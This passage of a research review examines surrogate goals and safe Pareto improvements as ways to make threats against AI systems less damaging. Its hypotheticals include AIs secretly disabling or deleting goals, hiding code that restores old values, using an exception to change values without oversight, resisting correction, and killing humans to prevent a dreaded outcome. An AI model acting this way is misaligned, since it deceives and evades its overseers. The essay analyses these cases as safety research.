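He described a deeper obstacle a year later, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. People judge what someone values largely by what she does. Alice avoids danger every day, which is good evidence that she wants to live, but a well-chosen surrogate goal never affects her behaviour, so nobody sees similar evidence for it. She could show that she has the goal by spending money on fighting platinum spheres, but that money would be wasted. AI systems might avoid this problem if their builders can make their goals visible to outsiders. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative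 Artificial Intelligence*, suggests zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove one fact without revealing anything else. The AI could prove that it has the surrogate goal without disclosing how it would respond to a threat.

### Why threats should not become less attractive

Baumann calls a change of goals threatener-friendly if it makes threats more attractive, threatener-hostile if it makes them less attractive, and threatener-neutral if it does neither. The platinum sphere goal might well be threatener-friendly, because death threats are illegal and threats to make spheres presumably aren't. He considers threatener-friendliness a defect because it helps extortionists gain resources.

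The problem with a threatener-hostile change is less obvious. Baumann argues that it invites punishment, as a policy of refusal does. To deter Alice from making the change, the threat of punishment has to influence her while she is still deciding. She doesn't care about platinum spheres at that point, so only a threat to something she already values, such as her life, can work. Making threats less rewarding for the threatener may therefore provoke the attacks that relocation is meant to deflect.

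He didn't consider this decisive and allowed that hostile measures might turn out to be valuable. The argument depends on a threatener who is willing to spend resources on punishments that benefit him only by deterring others. Building the goal into an AI from the start doesn't avoid the problem altogether, because the designers then make the decision, and a threatener who wants to deter them has to threaten what they care about, which is again human welfare.

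DiGiovanni writes in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An AI that expects to adopt a surrogate goal soon might first commit to a very tough bargaining policy, knowing that threats will then target a harmless outcome. It doesn't yet mind that outcome, so it has no reason to hold back, and the threatener faces a tougher opponent than before. If the AI adopts the surrogate goal first, it already wants to avoid the harmless outcome when it chooses its bargaining policy, which gives it a reason to hold back.

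DiGiovanni connects this with a condition he calls foreknowledge independence, which is related to threatener-neutrality but stricter. An agent satisfies it if it makes the same demands it would have made had it known beforehand that the other side would not go along with the arrangement. He leaves open whether agents need to satisfy this condition.

A perfectly neutral surrogate goal may not stay neutral. Better mining could make platinum spheres cheap, or industry could use up all the platinum. The cost of making the spheres also differs between threateners. Baumann suggests replacing the single surrogate goal with a rule that picks a suitable one for each set of circumstances. He hopes that future AIs will work out the details, perhaps with help from the threateners, who might explain how to do it in exchange for slightly better terms.

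### When the threatener knows his own costs better

If everyone knew all the possible losses, threateners would always choose the surrogate threat even if it were only slightly better for them. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, the target loses 5 by giving in. If it refuses and the threatener carries out the default threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Carrying out the surrogate threat would lose the threatener only 1.9. The threatener does equally well with either threat if the target gives in, and slightly better with the surrogate if the target refuses, so it never has a reason to make the default threat. By the demand formula, k(T − C)/2, reducing the threatener's loss by 0.1 raises the demand by at most 0.05. The Center does see a risk that such concessions add up if an AI protects its first surrogate goal with a second, the second with a third,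 and so on, making each slightly easier to threaten than the last.

A margin of 0.1 helps only if the designers know, to within 0.1, how much the threatener would lose by carrying out a threat. Much of that loss depends on his reputation and on how third parties would react, and he usually knows more about both than the AI does. The designers may therefore misjudge which goal he would rather threaten.

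In Baumann's 2019 model, the threatener's payoff from carrying out the threat is θO if he attacks the original goal and θS if he attacks the surrogate. A loss of 10 from carrying out the threat is a payoff of −10. The threatener knows both values, but the AI knows only their probabilities. He threatens the surrogate if θS is greater than θO, and the original goal otherwise.

A deflected threat saves the AI's side T if the threatener carries it out. With p as the probability of that, the expected gain from having the surrogate goal is

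p · T · P(θS > θO).

The cost comes through the demand. Writing −θ for C turns the demand formula into k(T + θ)/2, so a threatener who switches targets can ask for k(θS − θO)/2 more than before. If he doesn't switch, the demand stays the same. On average the bargaining loss is

k · E[(θS − θO)⁺] / 2,

where the plus sign means that negative differences count as zero.

Baumann's example models the threatener's payoffs as two normal distributions, each with a standard deviation of 1. The payoff from attacking the original goal has an average of 0, chosen for convenience, and the payoff from attacking the surrogate has an average of μ. A larger μ makes the surrogate a better target for the threatener. If the two payoffs are independent, their difference has an average of μ and a variance of 2, which gives the second and third columns below.

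Suppose one standard deviation is worth 10 units of utility, and T is 100, k is 0.5 and p is 0.1, as in the earlier example. The last three columns are then in the same units as the demand of 22.5.

| μ | Chance of deflection | E[(θS − θO)⁺] | Expected gain | Bargaining loss | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 2.05 | 9.2 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 4.00 | 10.0 | 10.0 | about 0 |

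The loss in the top row occurs even though neither target favours the threatener on average at μ = 0, because he can now choose between two targets and picks whichever happens to suit him better. In this model, then, a surrogate goal that deflects any threats at all is at least slightly threatener-friendly.

Raising μ from 2 to 4 deflects about eight more threats in every hundred but nearly doubles the bargaining loss, which then cancels the whole benefit. With these numbers, the best μ is about 1.2, where four in five threats target the harmless surrogate and the net benefit is about 4.6. Baumann concludes that designers can't make the bargaining loss arbitrarily small and still be confident that threateners will choose the surrogate.

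How much this matters depends on T. If T is 10,000 and nothing else changes, the gain at μ = 4 is nearly 1,000 and the bargaining loss is still 10, so near-certain deflection is well worth that loss. Baumann also says that for some values of T, p and k no degree of friendliness may be worthwhile, but that isn't strictly true in his own example. If the surrogate is a very poor target, the few threateners who choose it gain almost nothing, and the AI's side comes out slightly ahead, though not by enough to justify building the goal.

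The model probably understates the loss. It holds p and k fixed while μ rises, but a threatener who loses little by carrying out a threat is more likely to do so. That makes the threat more credible and the demand larger. The model also applies the Nash rule as if both sides knew θO and θS, even though only one side does. An AI that has to guess may refuse demands it would have accepted with better information.

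In another respect the example is too pessimistic, because it treats the two payoffs as unrelated. A ruthless threatener with no reputation to protect will lose little from either threat, and a cautious one will lose a lot from both. If the correlation between the two payoffs were 0.9, the spread of their difference would shrink to about a third of its size. Deflecting 92% of threats would then take a μ of about 0.63, and E[(θS − θO)⁺] would be about 0.65 instead of 2.05. These numbers support the advice in Baumann's 2017 post that a surrogate goal's vulnerability should rise and fall with that of the original. In the business example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the threatener would burn $100 instead of spending it on hostile adverts. This follows the advice in that both acts cost the same amount of money, though they could still affect the threatener's reputation differently.

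### When the threatener is unsure about the AI

A threatener may also be unsure how vulnerable the AI is, especially when the AI's goal is new and strange rather than familiar, like survival. Baumann's *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (2019) treats this case separately, in a model where neither side has private information and both know how uncertain the threatener is. The threatener estimates how vulnerable each goal is, based on how much the AI cares about it, what resources the threat would take and how others would punish him. He then threatens the goal with the higher expected payoff for him.

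If the threatener's payoff rises in proportion to the target's vulnerability, only average vulnerability matters, and the surrogate needs just a slightly higher average to be preferred. A threatener whose payoff rises faster than vulnerability likes uncertainty about it, and may prefer the surrogate even without a higher average. The problem is cautious threateners, such as one Baumann considers whose payoff is 1 − 1/x, where x is the target's vulnerability. This threatener does very badly if the target turns out to be nearly invulnerable, but gains only a little more from a very vulnerable target than from a fairly vulnerable one.

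Assume the threatener knows the original goal's vulnerability exactly, but his estimate for the surrogate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as suits a product of many independent factors. If the curve's standard deviation is 1, he will switch to the surrogate only when its average vulnerability is at least about 2.7 times the original's, and if it is 2, about 55 times. Baumann calls this a severe loss of bargaining power, although he isn't sure that real threateners have payoffs of this kind. He thinks designers can shift the average more easily than the spread, because the spread reflects what the threatener doesn't know. Evidence about how the AI really responds could matter far more to such a threatener than better terms.

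### Paying threateners for their doubts

DiGiovanni's agenda includes concession equivalence, a way he developed with several colleagues to specify how much better those terms should be. It concerns only how the AI responds to threats, so designers could use it without giving the AI a new preference.

DiGiovanni compares a surrogate threat with an equally credible threat against the original goal that would cost the threatener α times as much to carry out. The AI's policy is α-concession-equivalent if, for any demand, it is equally likely to give in to either threat. When α is only just above 1, choosing the surrogate saves the threatener slightly on costs and lets him raise his demand slightly at most. Executed threats do less harm, and neither side has much reason to bargain differently. DiGiovanni therefore regards this as approximately a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves every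 party at least as well off.

A tiny increase in α won't persuade a threatener who suspects a trick, so DiGiovanni proposes a larger α to compensate him for the risk. In the worked example, the default threat gains the threatener 22.5 with 90% probability and loses him 10 otherwise, for an average of 19.25. If he thinks there is a 20% chance that the surrogate goal is fake and the AI will ignore any threat against it, the surrogate threat at α = 1 earns him an average of only 13.4, so he stays with the default threat.

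Suppose also that the damage from a default threat grows in proportion to what the threatener spends on it. With a higher α, the same outlay of 10 is equivalent to a larger default threat, and the demand rises to 22.5α. He breaks even at an α of about 1.36, where the demand is 30.6. If the goal is genuine, humans then lose an average of 27.6 per threat, compared with 30.25 without relocation and 20.25 with a surrogate goal that everyone believes in. A doubt of 20% therefore removes about three quarters of the benefit, and a doubt of about 25% removes all of it. If the doubt is only 5%, he breaks even at an α of about 1.08, and most of the benefit remains.

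Compensation is hardest to arrange in the catastrophic cases where relocation would help most. The threatener already demands everything the AI controls in these cases, so a higher α cannot raise his demand. It can reduce his execution costs, but with assets of 100 and the other figures unchanged, the savings offset a doubt of only about 1%. To offset more doubt, the stronger threat must also make the AI refuse less often. Private information, however, can be dealt with at little extra loss, because designers can make the surrogate much easier to attack without letting the threatener extract more than the AI controls, although more threateners may find it worth trying.

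The alternative from Oesterheld and colleagues is to give in to default threats less often. This gives the threatener no extra leverage when he believes in the surrogate goal. When he doesn't, more of his default threats fail, so he has more occasions to carry them out.

### When several agents share the old goal

The cases so far involve threats against only one agent. Suppose Alice's relatives also want her to live, and each adopts a different surrogate goal. A threat to Alice's life puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat against one relative's surrogate goal puts pressure only on that relative. If five relatives would each pay 20 to save her, the death threat could bring in 100 and each surrogate threat only 20. Baumann worries that threateners would therefore go back to threatening Alice's life.

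They might not collect the full 100. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, extorting several people at once is difficult because each would like the others to pay. Anyone who pays also risks the threatener carrying out the threat anyway because someone else refused. A threatener may find it easier to deal with the relatives one by one.

Separate surrogate goals would help him do that. The same essay imagines that Alice's button destroys $1,000 belonging to each of ten people instead of $10,000 of Bob's. If the ten coordinate, a threatener who targets one of them has less to gain than from Bob but faces just as much retaliation, because the others join in. If they don't, he can threaten them one at a time without being punished. Relatives who all dread Alice's death have a shared reason to retaliate, but if each dreads a different harmless object, a threat against one gives the others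 no reason to respond. Separate goals could therefore draw some threats away from Alice's life while encouraging threats that nobody would otherwise have made.

Giving everyone the same surrogate goal doesn't work either. A colleague who cares only a little about Alice would rarely be worth threatening over her life, but if he adopts the family's surrogate goal at full strength, he exposes himself to threats he would not otherwise face. Baumann wants an isometric mapping, a rule that assigns a surrogate to every original goal and preserves the distances between goals. Any two people's surrogate goals would then overlap to the same extent as their original goals.

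He doesn't know how agents would agree on such a mapping. Agents can easily choose different goals by using long random numbers. But agents who can't communicate will choose the same goal only if some option stands out to all of them, and platinum spheres of a particular size don't. Even with a mapping, some agents might do better by departing from it. A rare surrogate goal may attract fewer threats, so its owner wastes fewer resources responding to them, though a common one may be safer if its owners are powerful enough to forbid threats against it. A single developer could easily give every copy of its AI the same surrogate goal, but rival developers whose systems all protect human life would have to agree on one, and each might gain by choosing a different one.

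## Would the AI keep a worst outcome chosen for being harmless?

Relocation achieves nothing if the AI gets rid of its new goal. An AI has good reason to keep most goals. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* uses the example of Gandhi, who doesn't want to kill anyone and refuses a pill that would make him want to, because he can foresee what he would do after taking it. A goal is reflectively consistent if an agent that has it would choose to keep it. Yudkowsky thought W, the term that makes the papers the worst outcome, was a rare exception.

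### Why the AI might drop W

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves a version of the Gandhi argument. In its model, an agent chooses at each step both an action and its utility function for the next step. An agent that scores future outcomes by its future utility function will adopt one that gives every outcome the maximum score, like a chess program that finds a bug and sets its own reward to 1. An agent that overlooks the effects of changing itself is indifferent to such changes and may damage itself by accident. But an agent that foresees these effects and judges them by its current utility function makes only harmless changes.

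The proof assumes that the rest of the world doesn't react to the agent's changes to itself. Yudkowsky's objection depends on the fact that threateners do react, because they look at what an AI dreads before deciding what to threaten. The only reason to write the string is that the AI's utility function ranks this as the worst possible event, so nobody would have a reason to write it if the AI's successor didn't have W. The current AI badly wants nobody to write the string, so its best option under W is to build a successor without W.

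The argument is sound for W, but the AI maximizes U = V + W, and V gives it a reason to hesitate, because if the successor dreads only what humans dread, threateners will go back to threatening to harm people. The table applies the earlier example (T = 100, C = 10, k = 0.5, one threat in ten carried out) to the AI's three options, assuming that threateners can see which one it chooses.

| What the successor dreads | What threateners threaten | Expected loss by U | Expected human loss |
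|---|---|---|---|
| Human catastrophe and the papers | The papers | 30.25 | 20.25 |
| Human catastrophe only | Human catastrophe | 30.25 | 30.25 |
| Human catastrophe and a new harmless thing | The new thing | 20.25 | 20.25 |

With equal weights, then, the AI gains nothing by deleting W, because it rates the papers exactly as bad as the catastrophe that would replace them. Any downside to redesigning itself would be enough to make it keep W.

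Real surrogate goals would be less evenly balanced. When threateners have private information about their costs, the best surrogate in the previous section's example saves humans 8.0 per threat but adds a loss of 3.4 from higher demands. The AI bears this loss without getting the benefit, because by its own values an executed threat against the papers is as bad as one against people. It therefore has a modest reason to delete W, even though this would leave humans worse off.

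W is also meant to protect against a sign error, and this gives the AI a stronger reason to delete it. For the protection to work, the AI must consider a unit of matter turned into paper worse than a unit used to cause suffering. An AI that worries about a flipped sign in its successor would therefore prefer that the successor fill the universe with suffering rather than paper, which deleting W would bring about.

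### The regress

The AI does best in the table's third row, where it replaces the papers with something else it doesn't mind. The designers used the same reasoning when they replaced human suffering with the papers. Baumann recognised this problem in an agent that has come to dread platinum spheres. Such an agent has an incentive to adopt a second surrogate to protect against threats involving the spheres, and then a third once it dreads the second.

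Humans might not notice the replacements at first, because every new surrogate is harmless too. Suppose each penalty has to be 2% larger than the last to attract threats. The AI still gains from each replacement. With the first, for example, it loses about 0.45 per threat in concessions but avoids a loss of 10 from executed threats that it no longer minds. By the nineteenth replacement, T has passed 144, the level above which relocation leaves humans worse off than no change at all. Threateners also have to keep track of which outcome the AI currently ranks worst, and one who loses track may threaten people instead.

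Even if the AI would never change its new worst outcome, threateners may doubt this if they know it has a motive to. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that adopts a new utility function to win other agents' trust but hides a virus near its own code that will later restore the old one. Other agents know this is possible, so they trust the change less. The AI may also have to spend resources searching for such a virus, because it can't be sure what its past self did. In the previous section's example, a doubt of 25% was enough to cancel the benefit of relocation.

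### An event that would happen anyway

As a repair, Yudkowsky suggested defining W around an event that humans don't care about but that would happen at least once on its own in the expected course of history. Deleting W would no longer prevent the event, so the AI would want a successor that also cares about preventing it. The designers would have to weight W so that the AI spends only a little effort on prevention and doesn't neglect V.

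The designers can keep the effort small in two ways, but only one leaves a utility gap big enough to attract threats. If they make the event trivial, with a weight of 1, a threatener who would lose 10 by causing it won't use it and will go back to threatening people. Instead, they can choose an event that is easy to prevent and give it the full weight of 100. Suppose the event is certain to happen once unless the AI gives up 1 to prevent it. Keeping W then leaves the AI 99 better off, which outweighs the extra loss of 3.4 per threat as long as it expects fewer than about 29 threats. Replacing W with a new surrogate would also leave the event unguarded, so this repair discourages the regress too.

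But if the AI can also stop a threatener from causing the event by spending 1, he can't extract more than 1 by threatening it. The designers therefore need an event that occurs naturally where the AI can easily prevent it, but that a threatener can cause somewhere the AI can't reach him. The AI may also get around the repair by building a simple machine to prevent the natural events and then deleting W from the successor that does the bargaining.

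The repair adds a little credibility, because observers can watch the AI preventing the event. But if the AI gives up 1 unit of value to prevent an event that would otherwise certainly happen, it shows only that it disvalues the event by at least 1 unit. To prove by its behaviour alone that it disvalues the event by 100 units, it would sometimes have to give up nearly 100.

### Making the AI value its new goals

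Baumann doesn't think Yudkowsky's objection is insurmountable. One of his replies is to have the AI care intrinsically about keeping its modified utility function. If deleting W carries a large enough penalty, the AI won't do it. It also won't delete the penalty first, since that would change its utility function too.

The penalty has to exceed what the AI expects to gain by replacing W. If it expects fifty threats over its lifetime, that gain is 500 by its own values, five times what it stands to lose from a single threat. If the penalty also applied to changes that other people make to the AI, a threatener who could tamper with its code would have a better target than the papers. Designers could avoid this by penalizing only changes the AI makes itself.

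Baumann admits in a footnote that he doesn't know how to implement the commitment, and that forbidding every change could be a mistake if good reasons for a change turn up later. Everitt and colleagues had a similar reservation about punishing self-modification. Some changes are useful, such as a rewrite that makes the agent compute faster without changing its behavior, and it may be hard to write a utility function that allows only the useful ones.

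Miller and colleagues suggest a more selective rule, under which an AI changes its utility function only if the change is an improvement by every utility function it has had so far. Their example is an AI that values only paperclips and agrees to value thumbtacks equally as part of an alliance. A stronger AI, which values thumbtacks and gives paperclips negative value, then threatens war unless the allies adopt its utility function. The first AI should agree by its new values, because the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips, and it ends up giving negative value to the only thing it originally wanted. The rule would have prevented this second change.

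This rule suits relocation well if the designers treat V as the AI's original utility function. It blocks an open deletion of W, because the expected loss measured by V would rise from 20.25 to 30.25. It also blocks a secret deletion. Threateners who didn't know about it would keep threatening to make the papers, and the successor would refuse them all. If they followed through half the time, the loss measured by U would be 50, compared with 30.25 if the AI kept W. Replacing W with another surrogate is no better by V, so the rule blocks the regress too. But the rule requires the full V, which Yudkowsky wanted to keep out of early AIs altogether.

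### Waiting for a threat

Baumann's second reply is the dormant goal. Until somebody makes a threat, the AI has only V. Judged by V, the dormant goal is an advantage because it reduces the expected loss per threat from 30.25 to 20.25. Baumann therefore thinks the AI has no incentive to remove the trigger while it still follows its original goals.

That seems right if threateners can see what the AI does. If they can't, an AI with only V would want them to believe the trigger works when it doesn't. It could then ignore every threat to produce the papers without harm to anyone it cares about. If the threateners found out, they would threaten people instead, and the loss would be 30.25. Disabling the trigger in secret is still worth the risk if the chance of discovery is below about 67%. A threatener who can work this out will want to inspect the trigger before relying on it. DiGiovanni raises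 much the same worry about an AI that fixes a tough bargaining policy before it adopts a surrogate goal.

A dormant goal also conflicts with Yudkowsky's repair, which keeps W in place by making the AI count natural instances of the event as bad. A dormant W gives those instances no weight. It also offers no protection if the sign flips before any threat arrives, because the AI then has only V to minimize. Designers would need another way to prevent sign errors. The website Reducing Suffering suggests error-correcting memory to guard against cosmic rays, but that wouldn't have caught the faulty code change at OpenAI.

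### Following a policy instead of changing the goal

Baumann's third reply doesn't require the AI to change its goals. An agent that uses updateless decision theory works out which policy, covering every situation it might face, would have been best to adopt from the start. It then follows that policy even after it receives a particular threat, rather than choosing the action that is best at that point.

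An updateless AI that cares only about V has an expected loss of 30.25 if its policy is to ignore threats to make the papers, because threateners will then threaten people. Its expected loss is 20.25 if its policy is to treat those threats as seriously as threats against people. So when somebody threatens to make the papers, the AI gives up 22.5 to prevent it, even though it doesn't mind the papers at all. An ordinary agent with the same values would ignore the threat. Since W was never in the utility function, the AI has no such term to delete and no reason to protect one surrogate with another.

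This is the neatest of the three replies, but the AI might prefer a different policy. With these figures, refusing every threat is better for V if it deters more than about 60% of them, and an updateless AI that believed this would refuse. The threatener must also be able to verify how the AI makes decisions, which may be no easier than verifying its goals. DiGiovanni treats a resolution to follow updateless decision theory as itself a commitment, so on his view the AI still needs a credible commitment. With no W in the utility function, a sign error again produces an AI that minimizes V.

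Paul Christiano, one of the judges who gave Baumann's post its award, prefers a policy that leaves the AI's goals alone. In the interview *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), he said that surrogate goals had seemed crazy to him at first but that he had become significantly more enthusiastic about them. He found it more plausible to offer a kind of bounty than to care about a random thing such as flying horses. Under this policy, anyone who proves convincingly that they could have made a dangerous threat, and that it would have worked, receives an outcome slightly better for them than the threat would have achieved.

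In the example, a threatener gains 19.25 on average from a default threat, so a bounty of about 19.3 would satisfy him. Humans would lose slightly less than with a surrogate goal, and nobody would carry out a threat. But the AI would have to work out what would have happened in a negotiation that never took place, including how likely it would have been to give in. Christiano called the question incredibly complicated and wasn't sure that the policy would work.

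### The cost of guarding something harmless

An AI that considers one outcome worse than all others may devote far too much to preventing it, even if it never considers changing its goals. Surrogate goals make this worse because the AI has to publicize that outcome for threateners to act on it, and pranksters will hear about it too. Printing a sheet of paper costs almost nothing. If the AI considers the printed sheet as bad as a loss of 10,000, and thinks there is a 1% chance that somebody will print it for fun, it would give up as much as 100 to remove the risk. In the earlier example, 100 was everything it controlled.

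The AI could also prevent the papers from being printed by killing everyone who could print them. If it ranks the printing as a hundred times worse than human extinction, a chance of more than 1% that humans will do it gives the AI a reason to kill them. Its designers might choose such a ranking without intending this result, because they consider extreme suffering on a vast scale a hundred times worse than extinction and want W to match it.

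The remedy is to make the harmless surrogate take substantial resources to bring about. If causing a loss of 100 takes 10 units of resources, and the penalty grows in proportion to the resources used, a prankster with 0.01 units can cause a loss of only 0.1. The AI then has about as much reason to guard against the surrogate as against a real atrocity that takes the same resources to commit. A penalty that applies only to threats would also stop the AI from guarding against pranks, provided it can tell a prank from a threat.

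### Worst outcomes that humans would welcome

The papers are merely harmless, whereas Armstrong's function has two excellent outcomes. He provided it in reply to the AI safety educator Robert Miles, who asked whether any utility function leads to good outcomes when an AI maximizes it and avoids bad ones when an AI minimizes it. The function assigns 1 to one excellent outcome, B1, −1 to the other, B2, and 0 to everything else.

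A sign error would only make the AI pursue B2 instead of B1. But the zeros become dangerous if the AI can't be certain of reaching its goal. The AI would prefer a 51% chance of B1 and a 49% chance of hell to a 50% chance of B1 and a 50% chance of an ordinary, comfortable world, because the first gamble scores 0.51 and the second 0.50.

The effect on threats is mixed. Suppose one point on Armstrong's scale is worth 50 in the worked example and the AI has nearly achieved B1. The worst threat against it is to bring about B2, which would lower its utility by 100 and supports a demand of 22.5 if the execution cost is 10. Carrying out that threat would give humans an excellent world, but hardly any threatener could build one. Most could only threaten to ruin B1, which would lower the AI's utility by 50 and supports a demand of 10 at the same execution cost. The threat to bring about B2 supports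 a larger demand than this only if its execution cost is below 60.

Armstrong's design therefore reduces an ordinary threatener's leverage by more than half, but an executed threat can still be a disaster. The AI scores a painlessly ruined world and a world full of suffering both at 0, so the threatener has no reason to choose suffering unless it is easier to bring about.

Baumann's version keeps V and chooses a surrogate goal whose violation would be good by V. The AI then tries to avoid an outcome that is ideal, or nearly so, and a threatener who carries out his threat benefits humans. Miller and colleagues give a similar example with agents who want to do harm for its own sake. An AI that wants paperclips makes itself averse to green ones, and enemies who want to hurt it then produce green paperclips. This would work only on enemies who hate the AI itself, because someone who hates what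 the AI originally wanted would not make paperclips of any colour.

In the business example from Oesterheld and colleagues, Bob's competitor could threaten to give $100 to a charity that Bob supports, and Bob's agent would treat this as seriously as $100 worth of hostile adverts. In the worked example's units, if carrying out the threat benefits humans by 50 and T and C are unchanged, the demand is still 22.5 but the expected human loss falls from 20.25 to 15.25.

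C, the threatener's cost, would probably fall, since people admire donors. If admiration reduced it from 10 to zero, the demand would rise to 25 and the human loss to 17.5, which is still better than with a merely harmless surrogate. If admiration more than covered the cost, he would want to donate anyway. The donation would then no longer be a threat in Schelling's sense, and the AI would have to fear anyone who wanted to donate.

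An AI that always treats an excellent outcome as the worst one will also work against anyone who tries to bring it about, including its designers. Baumann says making the goal dormant might solve this, although he considers the whole variant particularly brittle. But dormancy gives up the protection against sign errors, because a flipped AI would then minimize V instead of pursuing the excellent outcome, as it would if the goal were always active and the penalty large enough. Armstrong's function avoids this conflict by giving the AI a different excellent outcome to pursue.

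### Banning AIs from changing their values

Developers may rule out surrogate goals without meaning to. In a hypothetical case from DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda, developers who haven't thought much about surrogate goals try to prevent misalignment by strictly prohibiting their AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal, but the surviving AI could still face threats to create suffering. DiGiovanni suggests an exception that lets the AI adopt a surrogate goal when it can't consult humans. He thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment.

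The case for the ban is serious. Everitt and colleagues warn that AIs built on reinforcement learning may resemble the first type of agent they describe, which rewrites its goals so that everything counts as success. At worst, such an AI cares only about its own survival. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky's co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that by default AIs won't modify themselves the way we would want.

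An agent that passes Everitt and colleagues' test by protecting its current goals isn't reassuring either, because if its designers made a mistake in those goals, it will resist their attempts to correct it. Some researchers therefore want AIs to leave their values entirely to humans. Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom 80,000 Hours interviewed, works on AIs that willingly let people modify them and have basically no other goals. That approach is hard to reconcile with an AI that rewrites its own values whenever it sees a strategic advantage.

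DiGiovanni's exception would also require the AI to decide, without human oversight, that it can't reach any humans and that the change it has in mind really is a surrogate goal. A misaligned AI could use the exception as cover for a change it wanted anyway, and an honest one could choose a bad surrogate, such as something too easy to produce.

Designers can avoid much of the conflict by installing the surrogate goal before the ban takes effect. If the ban also covers any successors the AI builds, it then serves the same purpose as Baumann's penalty for changing goals and stops the AI from deleting W. Designers who aren't ready to choose a surrogate could word the ban to cover values but not bargaining policies. The AI could then treat threats against something harmless as seriously as threats against people, as in DiGiovanni's concession equivalence, without adopting any new values.

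## Theorems: when damage can fall while bargaining stays the same

The calculations so far needed a rule for how bargainers compromise, as well as numbers that designers may not have, such as how credible a threat is and how often threateners follow through. Designers need none of this to show that a change is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), meaning that it leaves every party at least as well off whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) defined SPIs and proved the first theorems about them in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*.

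In their setting, each principal hands a game to a delegate. A game lists each player's options and the payoffs for every combination of choices. The principals trust their delegates to play well but can't predict what they will do. Many games have several equilibria, which are combinations of choices where no player gains by switching alone, and there is no accepted theory for selecting one. The principals therefore don't assign probabilities to the outcomes.

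Let Γ be the original game and Π(Γ) the outcome the delegates reach when they play it. The principals can tell the delegates to play another game, Γˢ, with fewer options or different payoffs. Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if, for every principal,

u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty,

where u is that principal's own utility function, whatever payoffs the delegates have been told to pursue.

### The Demand Game

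Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that turns out to contain oil. Each country's parliament appoints a representative, who can either demand the desert or not, with or without an army. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

| Aliceland's choice | Bobbesia: army, demand | Bobbesia: army, refrain | Bobbesia: no army, demand | Bobbesia: no army, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army, demand | −5, −5 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
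| Army, refrain | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| No army, demand | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| No army, refrain | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Bobbesia does, Aliceland gets more by refraining with an army than by doing anything without one, so the unarmed options are strictly dominated. With those options removed, each side wants to demand the desert if the other yields, and to yield if the other demands it. If both demand it, they go to war.

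Suppose the parliaments agree to ban armies and tell their representatives to treat a standoff between two unarmed leaders as worth −5, although it is really worth 1 to each country.

| Who demands the desert | Original payoffs, with armies | Representatives' new payoffs | Countries' real payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −5, −5 | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
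| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same payoffs as before, so one who would have yielded to an armed demand should now yield to an unarmed one. Holding out against a demand still looks 5 worse than giving in, so leverage stays the same. The only real change is that each country gets 1 instead of −5 when both make demands.

Disarmament isn't an SPI unless the representatives are also given an artificial aversion to a standoff. If the parliaments banned armies but left the representatives with their countries' real payoffs, demanding the desert would always be better than refraining. It would bring 1 instead of 0 if the other side demanded, and 2 instead of 1 if the other side refrained. Both sides would therefore always demand and get 1. A country that would have won the desert under the old arrangement would get 1 instead of 2.

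### What the proof assumes

Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about the delegates. They never choose a strictly dominated option, and removing such options doesn't change how they play. They also play isomorphic games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if their options match one to one and each player's payoffs are related by

u = λu′ + c,

where λ is positive and both constants can differ between players. In the Demand Game, λ is 1 and c is 0.

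An agent that maximizes expected utility ignores such rescaling, as the earlier example of adding 500 to every utility showed. But the assumption also requires delegates to choose among several equilibria in the same way, whatever the options are called. A representative might be bolder in a standoff between leaders than on the brink of war, even with identical payoffs, and the guarantee would then fail.

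The general theorem is that Γˢ is an SPI exactly when every outcome the delegates could reach in Γ corresponds only to outcomes in Γˢ that are at least as good for every principal. Finding an SPI under the two assumptions is NP-complete, so no known fast method works for every game.

Each parliament also needs to make its instructions conditional on the other's. If Aliceland disarmed alone, Bobbesia could keep its army and get 5, leaving Aliceland with −5. Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this by having each parliament submit a computer program that can read the other's. The program plays the new game if the other program is analogous, and otherwise demands the desert with an army. A parliament that submits anything else can get at most 0, by refraining with an army. Neither has a reason to deviate as long as the original way of playing would have given it at least 0.

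### Who benefits

The guarantee covers the principals on both sides, judged by their own values. It doesn't cover the representatives, who still score a standoff as −5, or people without a representative in the game. It also doesn't make conflict rarer. Because it compares outcomes for a fixed way of playing, it doesn't address the objection that agents who know about the SPI may bargain differently.

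*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) extends the idea to a principal who chooses which game other agents will play and can judge the results by any preferences. This suits designers who care about human welfare and don't mind whether the threatener benefits. They need to show only that each possible outcome of the old game corresponds to an outcome of the new game that is at least as good for humans.

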